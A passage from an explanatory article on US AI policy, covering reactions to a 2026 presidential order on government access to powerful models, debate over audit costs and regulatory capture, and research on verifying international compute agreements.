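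David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control, for example by imposing costs that only large companies can afford. Sacks had also opposed the June order. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) cites reports that Sacks warned the president the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China.

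The cost of audits partly supports the charge. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year, which a leading laboratory could easily afford but which might put a start-up out of business. A rule that applied only to very large clusters would spare most small companies, but it would not stop the largest companies from shaping the technical standards to suit their own equipment.

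Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed the June order as a first step but wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security.

The Institute for Progress, the US think tank where Fist and Khan work, takes a position between these two. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the harm, but they want the government to prepare in case slowing down becomes necessary. They recommend accelerating research on verification technology so that parties that distrust each other can make agreements. They share some of Sacks's concern, since they reject any new regulatory system likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

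The same list recommends extending the US lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. China would have reason to suspect that a country with that aim would also use its monitoring equipment for spying. Much of the hardware in the designs and tests described earlier, including NVIDIA's chips and Google's cloud, comes from US companies. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even the suppliers' own governments. The cross-checks in the full system are meant to make such trust unnecessary.

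Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Research done now could therefore determine which agreements are possible later.
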